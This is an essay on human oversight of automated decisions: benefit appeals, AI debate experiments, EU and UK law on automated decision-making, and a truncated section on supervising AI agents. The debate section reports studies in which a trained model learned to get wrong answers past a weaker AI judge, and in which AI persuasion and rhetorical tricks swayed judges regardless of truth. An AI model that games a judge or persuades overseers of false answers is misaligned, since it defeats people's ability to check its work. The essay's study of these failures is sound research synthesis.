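Better judges would have helped people a great deal in the Netherlands but not much in Australia, where the clearest failure came after the tribunal had reached the right answer. South African applicants for social grants needed something more basic, a chance to tell someone what the money in their account was for. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, adds that people who had struggled to apply online also had to appeal online.

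### How many people appeal, and whether a lawyer helps

Even where appeals work well, most people don't use them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions reported that claimants appealed about 9% of the decisions on personal independence payment, a disability benefit, that followed an assessment between 2013 and 2020. Tribunals overturned about 5% of all these decisions, or roughly half of those appealed. Many claimants who didn't appeal were presumably content with an award, but some had probably given up. As with review requests in Australian aged care, the people who object are not a random sample, so their success rate can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions.

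Both sides can take part in appeals over unemployment benefit in Massachusetts, and these appeals often change the original decision. An official decides whether someone who has lost a job qualifies, and either the worker or the former employer can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States* reports that judges decided 21,682 of these appeals in 2009. Claimants won 47% of the appeals they brought and 75% of those that employers brought, so employers won 25% of theirs. Claimants brought almost two-thirds of the appeals, which implies that judges changed about 40% of the contested rulings. The judges were therefore not simply approving the original decisions, although some of their changes may have been wrong.

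Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski (2016), in *Do Lawyers Matter*, reviewed the existing research and found that people with lawyers did better in many areas of law, including government benefits. This may overstate how much representation helps, because lawyers can turn down weak cases and well-organised claimants may be better at finding lawyers.

Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, avoided the problem by running a randomised trial with 207 people who sought help with unemployment benefit appeals from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run clinic. Some were offered free representation, and the rest got the names and telephone numbers of other legal services. People who received the offer were no more likely to win, and the offer delayed their cases by about two weeks on average, as Giberson notes in *When Helping Hurts*. Two weeks is a long time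 for someone without wages, and the state was supposed to make every reasonable effort to finish these cases within 40 days.

Lawyers may still help claimants despite this result. Some people in the comparison group may have found a lawyer elsewhere, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. The trial was also small enough that it could easily have missed a 10-point improvement. If about half the claimants win without an offer of a lawyer, a study of this size has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. The hearings were also fresh trials of the facts, in which claimants could bring their own evidence and witnesses. A lawyer may add less there than in a procedure with strict rules about what a claimant can submit.

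Robodebt also suggests a benefit that the trial was not designed to detect. A claimant with payslips could show that her own debt was wrong, but it took legal knowledge to see that averaging could not establish anyone's debt. Amato had a legal aid lawyer and took her case to a court whose decision the government could not treat as private. One such case may matter more than hundreds of well-argued hearings about individual debts, but a trial that compared win rates would count it as a single win.

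### Making one appeal count for many

Sheehy and Ng propose an advocate who would act by default for people refused by an automated system. Software could approve a claim by itself, but a human administrator would have to review each refusal, and a separate body would monitor the whole system. The proposal would help people who do not know they have grounds to object or cannot manage an appeal, and it would focus human review on the decisions where a mistake harms the claimant most. Because humans would review only refusals, monitoring would have to catch wrongful awards.

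Having a person review every refusal could require a very large staff. In March 2023 about 14 million South Africans applied for the relief grant and SASSA approved 8.3 million. Spending 20 minutes on each of the other 5.7 million would take 1.9 million hours, or a month's work for nearly 12,000 full-time staff. If the reviewers could see only the bank total and the outdated databases, most of that time would be wasted. It would take less time to ask every refused applicant what the disputed deposit was for, and have a person review only the cases in which the answer could change the result.

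Australia has concentrated on what happens after someone wins an appeal. Several of the royal commission's 57 recommendations are meant to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish its decisions on significant questions of law and has a panel that can give guidance on recurring issues. Publication would have made Robodebt much harder to sustain, because journalists and legal aid lawyers could have counted the government's losses.

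Under a stricter rule, once a tribunal rejected a method that the agency was using on other people, the agency would have, say, 28 days to appeal publicly or stop using the method. Tribunals sometimes get the law wrong, and one mistaken decision should not shut down a national programme for long. The agency could ask a higher court for permission to continue while it appealed, but it would have to explain publicly why it thought the tribunal was mistaken. It would also have to suspend debt collection in the affected cases, because a family can repay a valid debt a few months late much more easily than it can recover from having to pay an invalid one.

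The Dutch experience is a reason for caution about any rule that spreads judgments quickly, because it will spread bad ones too. Lower-court judges would need a recognised way to tell the highest court that its interpretation was producing results nobody could have intended. They could refer a group of typical cases together, with figures on how much families owed and how small their original shortfalls had been. The benefits office had these figures, but judges who decide one appeal at a time rarely see them.

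## Experiments with two AI systems arguing before a judge

Appeals can correct an agency's mistakes only if somebody objects, and for many AI decisions nobody is available to object. One proposal, called debate, is to have a second AI system raise the objections. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

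### How a debate works

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large test that used questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a language model read a story, while the judge saw only a question about it and two possible answers. Each model had to defend one of the answers. In the first round, both wrote a short argument at the same time. In the next two rounds, each could read and attack the other's arguments, for instance by quoting a passage that contradicted them. Software marked the quotations that appeared in the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those. After the third round, the judge picked an answer.

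The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assigned the model the wrong answer half the time. An official who reads a single AI system's recommendation is in a similar position to the judge, though real recommendations are usually right more than half the time.

Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. When consultancy misled them, the most common reason was that they had failed to get the important quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the other model can supply those quotations.

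These judges lacked information that the debaters had. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, and debate again beat consultancy. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. In the tasks based on an article, judges did best when they read the article themselves. An asylum official would therefore probably do better to read the interview transcript than to read two models' arguments about it.

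### Human judges with opinions of their own

Officials often already have a view about the kind of person applying when they open a file. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people who already hold strong beliefs. They recruited 68 people, half of whom shared mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of them. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after a debate or a consultancy. Fact-checkers had already settled each claim using journal articles.

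In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments. They balanced their groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

| Experiment with human judges | Task | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Questions about an unseen story | 78% (60% unaided) | 88% (60% unaided) |
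| Rahman and colleagues | Disputed COVID-19 claims | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known developments | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

Debate did better each time, but the last result is weaker evidence. The percentages imply that only about 90 people judged those debates, and with two answers to choose from, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

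In the COVID-19 experiment, debate helped judges with mainstream beliefs mainly by protecting their correct judgments from a misleading adviser. Consultancy turned a right answer into a wrong one in 22.9% of these judges' sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. Each turned a wrong answer into a right one in about 15% of sessions. For sceptical judges, the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

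### When the system is usually right

Assigning consultants the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy easy for debate to outperform. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls consultancy "an especially weak protocol" and argues that earlier experiments made the wrong comparison. An agency is unlikely to use a system that is wrong half the time, so it needs to know how debate performs when the first answer is usually right.

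In the COVID-19 results, judges reached the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. After debates, they were right about 70% of the time. These figures allow a rough estimate for a system that makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, assuming that reviewers do as well as these judges did and that their accuracy after a debate is the same whichever side is correct.

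| | No review | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 0 | 37 | 70 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 0 | 144 | 270 |
| Errors after review | 100 | 207 | 300 |

Debate catches almost twice as many errors as consultancy, but it leaves the agency with three times as many errors as it started with. On these figures, debating every case is worthwhile only if the system is right less than about 70% of the time. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers chose difficult claims, and a reviewer who knew that the system was usually right would want stronger evidence before overruling it. Even so, the estimate is a good reason to save debate for doubtful or contested cases.

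An opponent that is free to agree may avoid much of this damage. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker AI model acted as judge. Adding the critic made the judge more accurate with three of the five combinations of models. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed roughly the same.

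The critic made no difference with the other two combinations. In those, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it could read the critic's opinion. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic is useful only if it notices things the judge would miss and the judge then checks them. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single critique may be enough.

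An agency could test this cheaply before adopting it. It could take old files from cases that a tribunal later heard afresh, remove the tribunal's outcome, and see whether the critic identifies the wrong decisions better than officials do. It would also need some independently checked files that nobody had appealed, because a critic that objected to every decision would appear accurate if tested only on successful appeals.

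### Persuasion and truth

Debate relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones, which may not hold now that AI systems are so persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The AI shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

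The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

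Supporters of debate can fairly reply that nobody was there to answer the AI in these conversations, so they were much closer to consultancy than to debate. Khan and colleagues found that selecting for more persuasive arguments made judges less accurate under consultancy but more accurate under debate, because the models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. If both sides are equally skilled, the outcome may depend on the evidence.

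That reply only partly succeeds, because rhetoric can still work when an opponent answers it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers used only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI model, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

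Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers treat this as an effect of speaking order. But that side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke first may have been easier.

Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence and logic on each side before they decide, much as some courts use checklists. An official's form could easily include this step, but nobody has shown that it would help. The participants who looked for physical evidence may already have been better judges.

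Limiting the length of arguments has more support. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model learned to get wrong answers past the judge. When the researchers added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room for complicated points.

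The training result matters to agencies because a supplier might adjust its system according to which recommendations officials accept. This would reward the system for persuading officials, who would have little chance to notice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI adviser that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time when nobody told them the correct answers afterwards, and 21% of the time when someone did. Officials who never learn how their cases turned out are in the same position as the people who weren't told.

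### Mistakes that both models share

The two debaters are often copies of the same model, so neither may notice an error that the model tends to make. The closest evidence comes from panels of AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between the judges' errors, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they always err together. The correlation was about 0.7 for panels drawn from one model family and above 0.94 for panels drawn from another. Mixing families did not make the errors independent.

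A standard formula, which *SLMJury* (2026) also uses, shows what this costs. If K judges have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth roughly

K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.7 are therefore worth about 1.3. Human panels may do better. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts after a debate and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, whereas none of their panels of AI judges gained significantly from voting. Having several officials vote on every file would be expensive, but an agency could afford it for the hardest ones.

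A model told to attack an answer may find a fault that it would miss if asked only for its verdict, so the evidence about panels may exaggerate the problem for debate. But this depends on the model actually attacking. In an experiment on drafting constitutions, *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) found that two of six model families could not keep up a hostile role. When assigned to be opponents, they made cooperative proposals from the start. An official reading such a debate might take the lack of objections as a sign that the decision was sound.

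Even two very different models will both miss a fact that isn't in the file. If an asylum summary omits a claimant's second detention and both models read only the summary, neither can mention it. Giving the critic the full transcript would fix that problem, and would probably help more than switching to another company's model.

### Discretion, credibility and the missing claimant

Researchers mostly test debate on questions with known answers. Two models could usefully argue over a claimant's payslips, but many administrative decisions depend on whether an official believes someone or on what a person deserves.

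Credibility is hard to settle by debate because there may be nothing to quote. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a model defending a wrong answer could invent a consistent story, and the judge could not detect this. A debate about whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth could easily leave the judge with two plausible stories and no way to check either.

Questions of value have no agreed answers to check a judge against. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had AI advocates argue real appeals on which human judges had split, and measured how far argument moved an AI judge. This can show that a judge is too easily swayed, but not how it should have decided. The debaters may also be biased. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for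 the side they already favour. If a model favours strictness about benefits, the case for refusing a claim may look stronger just because the model argued it better.

Debate could still be worthwhile in such cases. According to the study of split appeals, an advocate may raise a point the judge would not have thought of. An official who has read the best case for each side should also be able to give fuller reasons. An agency would have to justify debate on these grounds, since it could not claim that debate had made its decisions more accurate.

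The claimant's absence is harder to make up for. An artificial opponent loses nothing if the decision is wrong, and it has no information about what the R700 in a South African applicant's bank account was for. It can usefully flag that nobody asked her, but somebody then has to ask. A program that argued on her behalf without ever speaking to her would not give her the full opportunity to win that Mashaw's moral judgment model requires. Such a debate is better understood as help for the reviewing official than as adversarial review.

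Supporters can fairly answer that most people never appeal, so without an artificial objector there would often be no objector. This is a good argument for using a critic on decisions that would otherwise go unchallenged, but not for letting it replace appeals. The same technology could also help the claimant directly. Caputo proposes that a system which explains an agency's decision should also guide people through an appeal, particularly those who can't afford a lawyer. It would have to explain the real reasons for the decision, and the agency must not be able to adjust it to discourage appeals. Caputo would limit it to information about the process and its requirements, without advice on whether to appeal. Even so, the applicant could learn that the deposit was the problem and then explain where it came from.

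## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

Someone who wants to explain a bank deposit needs a right to be heard, and in Europe that right can depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision. Data protection law gives people extra protection when a machine decides their case alone. This protection does not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, because lawmakers assumed that the person would provide it.

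### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them to a similar degree, such as the refusal of a social benefit or an online loan. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result.

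Article 22 therefore relies on two of the three review designs. If someone weighs the case before the decision, the article doesn't apply, and the person affected depends on professional-judgment review. If nobody does, the person can object afterwards, which is closer to adversarial review, except that the objection goes to the organisation that ran the machine rather than to an independent judge.

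Regulators saw early on that companies could avoid Article 22 by adding a person who did nothing. Their 2017 guidelines required human involvement to be more than a token review. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that produced scores and left lending decisions to others. The court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so a bank employee's signature does not necessarily take the case outside Article 22.

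The ruling shifts attention to how much the score determined the result, rather than whether a reviewer was present, and a regulator could measure the score's influence. Suppose a bank's staff sign every loan decision, and refuse 85% of applicants who score just below 600 but only 15% of those just above. The two groups are nearly alike, so most of the difference in refusals must come from the score. The staff may still be right to follow the score, but they are adding little, and the applicant has a good argument for treating the score as the decision.

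People can contest a decision only if they know something about how it was made. In February 2025 the same court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and cannot refuse just by claiming a trade secret. But the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

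In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also state that a company may fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

### What Uber's reviewers did

Uber has had two disputes over Article 22, on different facts. In the first, it had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. It told the Dutch courts that a Risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case after the software flagged it. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023).

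The court's reasons are more useful than the phrase. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that nobody had heard the drivers or had personal contact with them. The court also had no examples or figures from Uber for cases in which the Risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

A conversation with the driver could easily matter in these cases. Uber's software checked for unnecessary detours that inflated the fare, among other things. A reviewer in Kraków checking the route will see the same detour the software flagged, but the driver may know that the police had closed the road. The appeal judges were in effect looking for some adversarial element inside the professional review, and it is hard to see how the reviewers could have caught this kind of mistake without one.

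The second dispute led to the large fine, a penalty of €824,990,000 that the Dutch authority announced on 21 August 2026 for conduct between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber automatically deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, permanently if the ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber did not tell drivers enough about these decisions. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

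Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated any permanent deactivations. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, also reports Uber's argument that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. Uber deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, but that number covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it is of little use for estimating the total. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision.

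If the authority is right about the temporary suspensions, no reviewer was involved, and the legal question is fairly easy. The Kraków case is the harder and more common kind. It suggests that a company should keep records of what its reviewers looked at, whom they contacted and what they changed, because a court may not accept the company's account of the review without evidence.

### Powers to intervene and better decisions

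The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates the system before anyone complains about a decision. Article 14, on human oversight, covers high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring and public benefits. Its purpose, as quoted in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), is to "prevent or minimise the risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), it requires that the people who oversee a system be aware of its limits and of automation bias and, where appropriate, be able to disregard, override or stop its output.

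These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 mostly assumes professional-judgment review. It describes what a capable overseer should know and be able to do, and a company can prepare for it by writing training material and building a stop button. Neither step shows that the overseer will catch errors, which was Green's objection to oversight rules generally. The Australian assessors would have failed this standard because they had no power to disagree, but a tired official with that power could meet it and still approve every decision.

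The European Data Protection Supervisor's test is whether oversight improves decisions, which is much closer to accuracy-focused review. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that "effective" oversight tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The paper is explicitly not a legal interpretation, so a company that fails this standard hasn't necessarily broken the law.

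The two kinds of standard can lead to opposite conclusions about the same reviewer. Reviewer C, in the earlier example, overrode outputs freely but left more errors than there would have been without review. C would probably pass a test based on powers, unless "competence" includes being right often enough, but would not meet the EDPS definition. The EDPS definition is better for the people affected, but a court deciding one person's case will rarely have the data to apply it.

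The EDPS also suggests that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is operating on its own, and supervise it accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool. British law has no such presumption, and whether it classes a decision as automated has large consequences.

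### How a thin review takes away rights in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that this changed the law from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The change does not apply to earlier decisions, and tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

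The safeguards in Article 22C give a person subject to a significant automated decision the right to be informed about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22A, however, a decision is automated only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, human review now determines whether a decision is "solely automated" and is also something the organisation must provide to comply with the law.

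The first job creates an awkward result. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If nobody reviews the refusals, Article 22C applies and the people refused can contest them. Suppose 10% do, and 80% of those succeed. If someone reviews the refusals and the review counts as meaningful, the people refused lose their Article 22C rights, however few mistakes the reviewer finds. Assume a thin review catches 2% of the mistakes and a thorough one 40%.

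| | No review | Thin review, counted as meaningful | Thorough review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the reviewer catches | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| Article 22C right to contest | Yes | No | No |
| Mistakes corrected after a contest | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| People still wrongly refused | 920 | 980 | 600 |

On these invented figures, the thin review leaves people worse off than no review at all. A reviewer has to catch more than 8% of the mistakes (10% × 80%) to outweigh the loss of the right. Keeping the right alongside the thorough review would correct another 48 mistakes, so from the refused person's side there is no good reason to provide only one of them.

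Thorough review costs money, and a company that pays for it may reasonably expect relief from other duties. But the company decides for itself, at least at first, whether its review is good enough. The right to information is also one of the rights that disappear, so a person refused after a thin review may never learn that a machine was involved and that they could dispute its role. They can still ask to see their personal data, which Rijo describes as how most people discover automated decisions, but they would need a reason to ask.

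The loss matters most to people with no other way to object. Rejected job applicants, unlike refused benefit claimants, usually have no separate right of appeal, and the ICO found that employers often misclassify these rejections. Most of the employers it dealt with thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, although the evidence suggested it was making them.

In one of the ICO's examples, software marks job candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice reads the green candidates' answers and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. Two people who applied for the same job can therefore have different rights, depending on whether anyone read their answers. The ICO is right to apply the test to each candidate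 separately, because an average across all candidates would conceal the ones nobody considered. It also means the employer is least likely to have noticed the people with the strongest claim to Article 22C rights.

The ICO lets employers choose between meaningful human involvement for every candidate and the Article 22C safeguards, and it can investigate those who choose neither. The complaint about the Home Office's enforcement tools involves a similar dispute, in which the department relies on the caseworker who accepts each recommendation.

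Two parts of the legislation could change what counts as meaningful involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, according to *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK’s new automated decision-making rules*. That leaves room for an argument like the one in SCHUFA. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, written before the bill became law, describes a new power that could have the opposite effect, by letting ministers decide when meaningful involvement has taken place. It warned that a government could use the power to waive restrictions where a human cannot practicably influence the technology.

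Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a stricter test. In September 2026 it concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". According to Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, the committee thinks reviewers should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

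A reviewer who sees a score before anything else, or an official who reads only a machine's summary, would struggle to meet the committee's standard. Having reviewers record a view before seeing the machine's output might help, though experiments on this had mixed results. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed without any commitments.

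### What officials must find out about the system

Public authorities have another duty, which comes from the courts and not from data protection law. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that it covers AI recommendations. (He is not the Aziz Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.)

The duty takes its name from Tameside, a council near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. After a local election, its new leaders decided to keep the grammar schools, but they had little time to select pupils for the coming year and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought this decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the earlier plan. When the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled on that order in 1976, Lord Diplock considered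 whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't established whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them.

Samiul Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation needs information about the system as well as about the claimant. In a made-up example, 100 homeless people apply to a council, and 40 of them are vulnerable enough to have priority for housing. A tool correctly recommends refusing priority to 54 of the other 60, but it also recommends refusing it to some of the 40. If it makes that mistake with 2 people, 2 of its 56 recommended refusals are wrong, or one in 28. If it makes it with 12, 12 of 66 are wrong, or nearly one in five. The recommendation looks the same on the official's screen in both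 cases, so an official who doesn't know the tool's record can't sensibly decide how closely to check the file.

Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring accuracy-focused review, because an authority can learn how reliable a tool is only by checking a sample of its results. It also covers decisions that Article 22C leaves out, because it applies whether or not a human was meaningfully involved. One good evaluation could serve every official who uses the tool, so the burden need not be heavy.

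The duty is weaker than it sounds, however, because the authority chooses what inquiries to make, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought them sufficient. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the court held that an authority must make an inquiry only if the missing information is so central that deciding without it would be irrational, even if the inquiry would be sensible or desirable. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central the system's reliability becomes.

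Craig's worry seems justified. An authority that ran a small, poorly designed test could probably show that it had inquired, much as the Home Office could point to a pilot in which specialists removed the faulty asylum summaries. Huq's reading would still catch authorities that had checked nothing, which would be an improvement. But it remains an argument in a blog post and does not cover private companies such as Uber. A claimant would also need to know about the tool and be able to afford a court case.

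### Whether somebody has to think about each case

An authority could know its system's error rate precisely and still have officials sign recommendations they had not considered. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, thinks in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) that this would usually be wrong, even if the recommendations were good. He treats thinking a case through as a duty the decision-maker cannot delegate.

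His main example is Nevada's plan to use a Google AI service in appeals over unemployment benefit. The system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then draft a ruling with reasons. A human referee would sign or revise it. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If a referee disagreed with the draft, the agency would investigate the discrepancy, so it would be less trouble to agree, as with the Home Office's enforcement tool.

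Pasquale finds support in an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, about a planned bridge to Hindmarsh Island. A minister had to consider submissions about land that Aboriginal women held sacred, and he relied on a summary of them. The judges held that he had to form his own view of what the submissions said. Justice Kiefel wrote that "a mere summary of them cannot suffice." Pasquale accepts that a minister need not read every page of a 700-page file, and that nobody needs a reasoned ruling when a camera films a car running a red light. British and Australian courts can also overturn a decision if the official relied so heavily on technology that they never exercised their own discretion. American law has no equivalent doctrine.

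Adam Samaha, another American law professor, is more tolerant of rubber-stamping. In a passage that Pasquale quotes, he argues that it need not be self-serving and can be one of the "designs to achieve decision quality at tolerable cost", or a second-best response to overwork. Nevada's figures lend his view some support. Suppose referees have 1,200 hours for 1,000 appeals. At three hours each, they can decide 400, and 600 people wait. If they instead spend five minutes on each of 620 appeals, they can still spend about three hours on each of the other 380, so almost as many people get a careful decision and nobody is left waiting.

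This trade-off is worthwhile if the drafts are mostly right, if referees pick the right 380 cases, and if anyone whose case got five minutes can ask for three hours. The last condition is a problem in Nevada because the referee's hearing is already the appeal, and experts quoted in the press warned that a court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own. A wrong finding of fact that a referee signed without checking could therefore be very hard to correct. Rubber-stamping is easier to defend at the first decision, where a proper hearing is still to come, and when the organisation admits to it. British law discourages that admission because Article 22C then applies.

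Samaha doubts that auditors could police thoughtfulness. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, random audits cost money, and the courts that might want such checks often can't set them up. Seeded errors avoid the problem of defining and verifying rubber-stamping, because they test only whether reviewers catch mistakes. This would satisfy someone who values thinking because it leads to better decisions. Pasquale would want more, whatever the error rate, since he believes that a person facing a refusal is owed the attention of someone who can understand how it will affect them.

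Pasquale does accept one large exception. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, he and Malgieri reject the use of AI-written reasons to justify a decision that a scoring system reached on other grounds. They argue partly that predicting the next word differs from understanding a text, but this argument is weak now that models have improved so much. Their stronger argument is that reasons written afterwards do not disclose why the system produced the score, so a claimant who responds to them is not responding to the actual grounds for the decision.

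But they would let a score speed up awards to the neediest claimants without written reasons. The American disability programme already uses software to identify applications that name certain very serious diseases, so that staff can handle them first. Of about 1.04 million claims filed in one year, officials initially approved 36%, and 59% eventually succeeded, so more than 200,000 people waited for benefits they were due. Quick approval would have helped many of them, though the agency would have to check a sample of awards for mistakes.

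## Human approval of what AI agents do

Under Nevada's plan, a referee would sign one ruling about one worker at a time. A person who supervises an AI agent may get hundreds of requests in a single session, most of them for harmless steps. Some steps are impossible to undo, and others do damage only in combination. The supervisor also relies partly on the agent's account of what it did. Other people affected by the work may not know that an agent did it.

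Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents write code and run commands on a developer's computer. This should be one of the easier settings for review, because developers understand the work and usually suffer the consequences if it goes wrong.

### One task and four places to check it

Suppose a benefits office tells an agent to stop childcare payments for families whose nursery, Sunflower, has closed. The agent finds 212 families in the database, stops their payments and writes to them. But the area has two nurseries called Sunflower, and 40 of the families use the one that is still open.

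An official could check the agent's plan before it starts, or check each tool call (a request for another program to do something, such as change a record). Afterwards, the official could check the finished work or the log of every step.

| Review point | What the official sees | Does the mistake show? | What the official can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
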